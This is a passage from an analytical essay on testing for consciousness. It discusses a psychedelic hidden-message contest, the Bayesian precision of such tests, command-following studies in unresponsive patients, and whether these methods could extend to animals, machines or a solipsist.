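His first example, an animation of a hidden letter C, was weaker than the idea. He concedes that a sober person may be able to work out the letter. A person on LSD should immediately notice gaps between the columns of the animation, which a sober person should notice only after careful inspection. He also shows a version he made to simulate the view under LSD, in which each bright spot fades gradually.

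The Qualia Research Institute, where Gómez Emilsson works, later ran a contest for such messages. Its announcement asked artists for encodings "only meaningful when experienced on psychedelics". A panel from the institute's network rated each entry from 0 to 10 on how well it separated sober from drugged viewers, how much information it carried, and how beautiful it was. These scores had weights of 3, 2 and 1, respectively.

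Gómez Emilsson (2023), in *Non-Ordinary States of Consciousness Contest*, reports that only three entries seemed to work, all of them using tracers. One judge estimated that reading the winning video easily would take about 100 micrograms of LSD, and another estimated about 150. Some judges took a drug but could not read the messages because their visual effects were too weak. He calls the result the first clear demonstration that psychedelic states have a real perceptual advantage in computation.

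The contest does not provide good evidence of how well the videos separate the two groups. Gómez Emilsson does not report a sober comparison group or the number of judges who read each message correctly. The judges also knew they were looking for hidden messages. The artist who made the winning video says that one person on a psychedelic read its message without knowing it contained one, which is encouraging but only one case.

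Some sober people can read the messages too. Several judges found that once they had read a message on a drug, they could see it sober by directing their attention in the right way, but at least two others tried this and failed. The panel ranked one video third partly because it was possible to read sober.

A better experiment would show new videos to sober and drugged viewers, ask everyone to write down the message, and include some videos with no message. The viewers would probably know which group they were in, since a strong dose is hard to mistake for a placebo, but they would still have to identify the message correctly.

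Ordinary software can also recover a message. The artist behind the second-placed video explains that anyone can do it in a video editor by adding an echo effect that keeps 60 images on the screen, each 0.033 seconds after the last, so that about two seconds of video appear at once. *Revealing Information by Averaging* describes a related technique that hides a picture in a video so that a program can recover it exactly by averaging the frames. A fixed camera can reveal the picture without any software if the shutter stays open long enough.

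The tracers may well help a person on LSD read the message, which would give them an advantage over a sober person with the same eyes and no equipment. But the task only requires retaining the earlier pieces until the later ones arrive. A camera can do this with a long exposure, and nobody would conclude that it had experienced tracers.

### Why the same design cannot yet detect consciousness

All these tests distinguish one kind of experience from another in people everyone already assumes are conscious. Someone who cannot find the red triangle still sees black digits on a white page, and a sober viewer still sees flickering lines.

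Ward and colleagues could reasonably connect the higher scores with synaesthesia because the control group was otherwise similar. Both groups had an average age of about 34 and included three males. The controls also showed how well people can do the task without synaesthetic colours, which nobody could have worked out by reasoning alone.

To test in the same way whether the colour puzzle requires experience, researchers would need to compare a group with experience, such as ordinary adults, with a group that has none but matches the first in eyesight, memory, intelligence and willingness to follow instructions. Members of the second group would be zombies in the loose sense that Gómez Emilsson uses, and nobody knows how to find any.

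The available substitutes differ from the adults in too many ways. People under deep general anaesthesia may have no experience, but they cannot attempt the puzzle, so their failure would not show which of their missing abilities the puzzle requires. A pocket calculator presumably has no experience either, but whether it passes depends only on whether somebody has given it the colour formula.

Researchers would also be unable to rely on reports. Ward and colleagues learned by asking that 17 synaesthetes had seen no colours. Researchers can reasonably believe such an answer from a person who knows what seeing a colour is like, even though people sometimes misjudge their own experience. But if they are testing whether a candidate has any experience, its statement that it saw red is part of what they have to assess.

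The tasks are also difficult for reasons specific to people. Elizabeth's feat would be impressive because people cannot normally remember 10,000 random dots. A computer can store one such black-and-white pattern in 1,250 bytes, compare it with the second and find the shifted region almost immediately. Success that is strong evidence of an unusual image in a person is therefore no evidence of one in a computer. A tester would need to know what else an unfamiliar candidate could do before drawing a conclusion from its success.

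Comparisons within one person come closer to what is needed. In blindsight, for example, a researcher can compare a person's responses to things they say they see with their responses to things they say they don't see. If people could never do a certain task without being aware of the stimulus, that would support the idea that human brains need experience to do it. An octopus or a machine might still be able to do the task in another way.

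## How precise a test can be when nobody knows who is conscious

The high precision that Gómez Emilsson claims for his test depends on its sensitivity, its false-positive rate (the share of non-conscious candidates that pass, or 100% minus the specificity), and the prior probability, which is the probability assigned before the test that the candidate is conscious. He gives no figure for any of them.

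### What a pass is worth

Suppose 5% of conscious candidates solve the puzzle and 0.1% of non-conscious candidates pass in some other way. If half of 100,000 candidates are conscious, 2,500 conscious candidates and 50 non-conscious ones pass. The precision is 2,500 out of 2,550, or 98%.

If only 1% of the candidates are conscious, 50 of the 1,000 conscious candidates pass, along with 99 of the 99,000 unconscious ones. Precision falls to 50 out of 149, or about 34%, so most of the candidates that pass are unconscious, even though the test's error rates are the same as before.

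With s for the sensitivity, f for the false-positive rate and p for the prior probability, the general formula is

precision = sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

The likelihood ratio, which Rivelli uses for his test, does not depend on the prior. For a pass, the ratio is s/f, which here is 5% divided by 0.1%, or 50. A pass therefore raises prior odds of 1:1 to 50:1 and odds of 1:99 to 50:99. For a failure, the ratio is (1 − s)/(1 − f), or about 0.95, so a failure barely changes the odds.

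| Prior probability | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 50 | 98% | 49% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 50 | 34% | 0.95% |
| 50% | 1% | 5 | 83% | 49% |
| 1% | 1% | 5 | 5% | 0.96% |
| 50% | 5% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 5% | 1 | 1% | 1% |

In the last two rows, non-conscious candidates pass as often as conscious ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass is no evidence of consciousness.

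Low sensitivity also makes a pass weaker evidence of consciousness, unless the false-positive rate is much lower still. Suppose Gómez Emilsson made the puzzle harder, so that only 0.5% of conscious candidates solved it, but non-conscious candidates passed as often as before because their program handled the harder version just as well. The likelihood ratio would drop from 50 to 5.

For a single candidate, the prior is a degree of belief, and people can reasonably disagree about it. Negro and Mudrik warn in *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases* that a 0.6 probability that a system is conscious describes our uncertainty and does not mean the system is 60% conscious. Two testers who start at 50% and 1% can watch the same trial, agree on how good the test is, and end up at 98% and 34%.

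### Why nobody can measure the false-positive rate

Researchers could measure the false-positive rate directly only with candidates that they already knew were not conscious.

Suppose researchers had n such candidates and none passed. The true pass rate, f, might still be above zero. The chance that all n fail is (1 − f)ⁿ, and researchers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make this chance less than 5%. The highest remaining rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

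If none of 60 non-conscious candidates passes, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 5%, and if the test's sensitivity is also 5%, a pass might be no evidence of consciousness. Lowering that upper bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 candidates with no passes. At the same sensitivity and a prior of only 1%, being sure of 99% precision would require a bound of about 1 in 196,000, so close to 590,000 non-conscious candidates would all have to fail.

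The candidates used to measure a test's false positive rate would also have to be of the right kind. Negro and Mudrik think we can safely attribute consciousness to healthy adults and deny it to shoes and socks, and that researchers can calibrate tests on such clear cases. Three thousand socks would certainly all fail the colour puzzle, but that would bound the false positive rate only for socks, not for anything capable of attempting the puzzle.

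Computer programs can attempt the test, but 3,000 copies of one program amount to a single trial. If the researchers collected 3,000 different programs, the number that passed would depend largely on how many contained the colour formula, and therefore on how the researchers had chosen them.

Even if a candidate passed, someone would have to decide whether the result was a false positive. Negro and Mudrik describe a dispute of this kind over a test that an animal passes by learning when food is worth enduring a harmful stimulus, such as a heated feeder. The tiny worm *C. elegans* passes. The philosopher Liz Irvine argued in 2020 that the worm is too simple to be conscious, so the test must be invalid. Someone with more faith in the test could conclude that the worm is conscious, and the test result cannot settle which of them is right.

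Part of the false-positive rate is easier to measure. Lucky guesses, leaks and faulty equipment would produce false passes for any candidate, so researchers could estimate how often these occur by running the procedure on ordinary people who are not working on the puzzle. They could not estimate how often a candidate without conscious experience solves the puzzle by its own efforts.

### Command following in unresponsive patients

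The command-following test for unresponsive patients is the closest thing to a working version of the puzzle test. In both tests, the examiner gives a mental task to someone whose consciousness is in doubt and checks for the result in an unusual way.

In *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (2006), Owen, Coleman and colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman who had shown no sign of awareness since a road accident five months earlier. When they gave her the instructions about tennis and walking through her home, activity increased in the same brain areas as in healthy volunteers, one involved in preparing movements and the others in navigation. They wrote that the results "confirmed beyond any doubt that she was consciously aware."

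Greenberg (2007), in *Comment on “Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State”*, replied that the patient's brain might have reacted unconsciously to the last word of each command. In a comment with the same title, Nachev and Husain argued that the evidence did not securely establish that she was aware or capable of intention.

Owen and colleagues answered that the activity had lasted for the full 30 seconds of each task, until they told her to rest, whereas an automatic reaction to a word is brief. Monti, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues later dealt with the objection more directly in *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness* (2010). They asked a patient yes-or-no questions about his life and told him to imagine playing tennis for one answer and moving around a familiar place for the other. The signal to begin was always the word "answer". His brain activity matched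 the correct answer to five of the six questions. An automatic reaction to the same word each time could not have produced activity that varied with the correct answer.

Greenberg's objection is a small-scale version of the zombie objection, since it proposes an unconscious process that would produce the same result. Researchers could test it because they knew enough about how human brains react to words to design a task that an unconscious reaction would fail. Nobody knows enough about how an unconscious candidate might solve a colour puzzle to design a similar task.

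The largest study so far, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), shows how many people the test misses. It covered 353 patients at six centres, using brain scans, electrical recordings from the scalp, or both.

| Response to commands at the bedside | Patients | Followed commands in the brain-based test | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| None that anyone could see | 241 | 60 (25%) | 181 (75%) |
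| Visible | 112 | 43 (38%) | 69 (62%) |

The important patients for judging the test are the 112 in the second row, because observers had independent evidence that they could follow commands. Of these patients, 69 failed the test, so its sensitivity in this group was about 38%.

Nobody has a matching group of patients who are certainly unconscious, so any false-positive rate is an assumption. If it were 5%, a pass would have a likelihood ratio of nearly 8 and raise a prior of 50% to about 88%. A failure would lower the same prior to about 39%.

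### Why a rate measured in people does not carry over

Bayne and colleagues point out that a test's specificity depends on the population. The specificity of command following is questionable even in people, because patients sometimes obey commands during absence seizures, a type of epileptic seizure in which they seem unconscious. It isn't clear that they are fully unconscious, though, and the commands they obey call for well-practised movements such as walking or clenching a fist. The puzzle requires counting the steps between two colours, which is not a well-practised movement, so among people it may well be more specific than command following.

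A machine can also reach the answer with a light sensor and the colour formula. Suppose that 20% of the non-conscious machines in some group have both and so would pass, and that 25% of the conscious machines would pass. The likelihood ratio is then 1.25, and a pass raises a 50% prior probability of consciousness to about 56%. The ratio for the same answer from a person might be 50.

In *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, McClelland (2024) argues that we have no usable evidence about consciousness in machines. He imagines an AI system with every feature scientists would treat as a strong sign of consciousness in an animal. The system may have these features because it is conscious, or because it mirrors the processes of conscious beings without experiencing anything. All the evidence about which features go with consciousness comes from living organisms, and it fits both possibilities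 equally well. He calls this an epistemic wall.

McClelland thinks there is no evidence either way, rather than evidence that is evenly balanced. On this view, the tester does not know the likelihood ratio and has no grounds for setting it to 1 or to 50. He allows cautious conclusions about animals such as octopuses, so his argument leaves open drawing conclusions from a bridge between two human brains, but it rules out interpreting the result in the same way when the candidate is a machine.

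He also says that a deep explanation of consciousness would remove the wall, meaning an explanation of why a given process is experienced when it might have gone on unconsciously. That is a higher standard than philosophers of science usually set. Mckilliam, in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, notes that they usually count a theory as explaining something if it lets people predict and control it. This lower standard would help with patients, because doctors can predict who will recover and then wait to see, but not with a machine, because nobody can check a prediction that it feels something.

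### Borrowing support from an accepted test

If nobody can count false passes, a tester needs some other reason to trust the test. Bayne and colleagues distinguish three strategies for validating a test. One, which they call redeployment, is to show that the new test is a variant of one people already accept. For example, doctors accept that a patient who squeezes a hand on request is showing a sign of consciousness. Accepting the same sign from a patient whose response to a request appears only in a brain scan requires little further assumption.

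This argument could support the puzzle test for human patients. A patient who solves the puzzle has understood an instruction, kept it in mind and carried it out over several hours, so a pass would deserve at least as much trust as a pass on a command-following test. It would deserve more in one respect, because five correct counts could not be an automatic reaction to a word.

Bayne and colleagues mention two limits of the strategy. It cannot extend a test beyond the population in which people accept the original test, so it could not show whether an octopus or a machine is conscious. It also assumes that the original test is valid, so it cannot explain why obeying commands should be a sign of consciousness. The strategy therefore works best where doctors already have simpler tests, and does not work for the candidates that led Gómez Emilsson to look for a new one.

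### Relying on a theory

A theory of consciousness can also support a test. Gómez Emilsson essentially takes this approach, trusting the puzzle because of his theory of phenomenal binding.

Bayne and colleagues see three difficulties with such arguments. Researchers take at least 22 theories seriously, and none is generally accepted. Most theories describe adult humans, and it is often unclear what they imply about anything else. The reasoning can also be circular, because scientists judge theories by their predictions about who is conscious, and need tests to check those predictions.

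All three apply to the theory of binding. Few researchers accept Gómez Emilsson's version of it. His evidence comes from people, mostly people whose binding has broken down. And it would be circular to cite successful candidates as proof that binding does useful work, and then cite that work as proof that the candidates were conscious.

The disagreement over whether only experience can solve the puzzle limits how much a pass can show. Suppose a conscious candidate passes 5% of the time. If only experience can solve the puzzle, a candidate that is not conscious will always fail. If something else can solve it too, suppose that candidate also passes 5% of the time. A tester who is 80% sure that only experience can solve the puzzle should then expect a candidate that is not conscious to pass 1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 5, so a pass raises a 50% prior that the candidate is conscious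 to 83%. To reach the 98% in the first row of the table, the tester has to be 98% sure of that premise before the trial begins, and hardly any claim in the philosophy of mind deserves that much confidence.

A test can be useful independently of the theory that inspired it. To calculate the perturbational complexity index, doctors send a magnetic pulse into a patient's brain and measure how complex the electrical response is. The idea came from integrated information theory, but Negro and Mudrik point out that the index predicts which patients will recover consciousness so well that people who reject the theory can still use it.

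Researchers could build trust in the puzzle test for patients in the same way, by recording who passed and seeing who later recovered. Those who recovered might even remember the trial. Bayne and colleagues note that the relevant outcome is much harder to identify for infants, animals or AI systems.

### Starting with people and working outwards

Bayne and colleagues prefer a strategy that treats consciousness as a natural kind, a category that exists in nature and not just a convenient grouping. Gold is the usual example. Everything with atomic number 79 shares a set of properties, so a chemist who finds some of them can infer the rest. If consciousness is like this, its signs should occur together because they have a common basis, and scientists could find that basis by refining their tests step by step.

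According to Schwitzgebel, thermometers developed from sensations of hot and cold. People noticed that fluids expand when they feel hotter, and then used the fluids to correct the sensations. For instance, lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has just been in hot water. Early instruments disagreed because different fluids expand in different patterns, but scientists corrected one against another until the results converged.

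Researchers testing for consciousness would begin with healthy adults, who can say what they experience, and check which tests agree with these reports and with one another. They would then try the tests on a similar group, such as unresponsive patients or infants, and adjust their confidence in each test based on how well it agreed with the others. They would move on to very different candidates only after several such rounds.

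In the first round, researchers could use the colour puzzle to check whether adults can count colour steps when the patches appear too briefly for them to report seeing anything. Negro and Mudrik describe a test for animals that uses a similar contrast. A cue signals that the animal's reward will appear somewhere else. The animal passes if it learns to respond faster when the cue is easy to see, but not when the cue is too faint or brief to see consciously.

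The puzzle would be much harder to validate in the next round, because nearly all infants, animals and patients with severe brain injuries would fail it whether they were conscious or not. Researchers could therefore learn little by comparing its results with those of other tests. They would then be extending the puzzle directly from healthy adults to machines, without the intermediate groups that are supposed to justify each extension.

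In *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, Brown, Paul and Birch argue for starting with a wider range of cases, including many kinds of animals, because there are plenty of animal tests and researchers can apply them to many species at different ages. They also see a problem with tests for patients, which might detect states such as coma and wakefulness that could in principle occur with or without experience.

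In their reply, *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy*, Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) agree that animals are important but insist on starting with people. For example, scientists look for signs of dreaming in sleeping animals only because people woken from a similar kind of sleep reported dreams. Under either approach, a test that very few animals can attempt would contribute little.

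Using several tests together also helps because different tests are less likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose a patient passes one test, giving a likelihood ratio of 10, and then fails the colour puzzle, giving a ratio of 0.95. If the tests' errors are independent, the combined ratio is 9.5, so failing the puzzle makes almost no difference. Passing it would make a large difference, but only if researchers knew the puzzle's false-positive rate in that population.

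More recently, Negro and Mudrik have proposed that researchers should attribute consciousness to a new kind of system only if its structure matches ours in the respects that explain consciousness or are explained by it. Scientists reasoned similarly when they inferred from sound's resemblance to water waves that sound consists of waves. By this standard, a correct answer to the colour puzzle would matter less than how the candidate reached it.

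The preprint *How to discover the natural kind of consciousness under population shifts* recommends that researchers state how similar they think two populations are, and use a statistical model in which that judgement determines how much they infer about one from the other. It also questions whether any one set of properties will be found together in humans, animals and machines.

In January 2026 Schwitzgebel judged that the strategy would fail if consciousness is a loose mixture of features or splits into several kinds. He thought such a failure could still be informative, as it was to learn that air is not a single substance. He did not rule out success, but called a well-supported theory covering all possible creatures "a distant hope".

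### What one pass would do for a solipsist

Gómez Emilsson expects a single genuine pass to refute solipsism, but a solipsist can doubt that any pass is genuine. How much a correct answer should change the solipsist's mind depends on the probability they start with. With a likelihood ratio of 50, someone who gives other minds a 1% chance should move to 34%, and someone who starts at 1 in 10,000 should move to about 0.5%. Someone who is certain that there are no other minds will not move, because evidence cannot raise a probability of zero.

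Repeating the trial could overcome a low prior if the results were independent. Three passes, each with a likelihood ratio of 50, would then raise a prior of 1 in 10,000 to about 93%. But as with Rivelli's repeated conversations, the results may not be independent. If the solipsist is dreaming, for example, the same dream could produce all three passes, and the second and third would add very little to the first.

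A solipsist also doesn't have to accept the ratio of 50, because it assumes that non-conscious candidates almost never pass. Solipsists believe that they are surrounded by non-conscious beings who hold conversations, write poetry and complain about toothache. Counting the steps from cyan to orange seems easier than that, so a solipsist has no reason to expect these beings to find it especially difficult.

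A solipsist could also easily measure the false-positive rate by testing other people, since a solipsist believes none of them are conscious. If 150 out of 3,000 people passed, Gómez Emilsson would count the passes as correct detections, for a sensitivity of 5%, while the solipsist would count them as false positives, for a false-positive rate of 5%.
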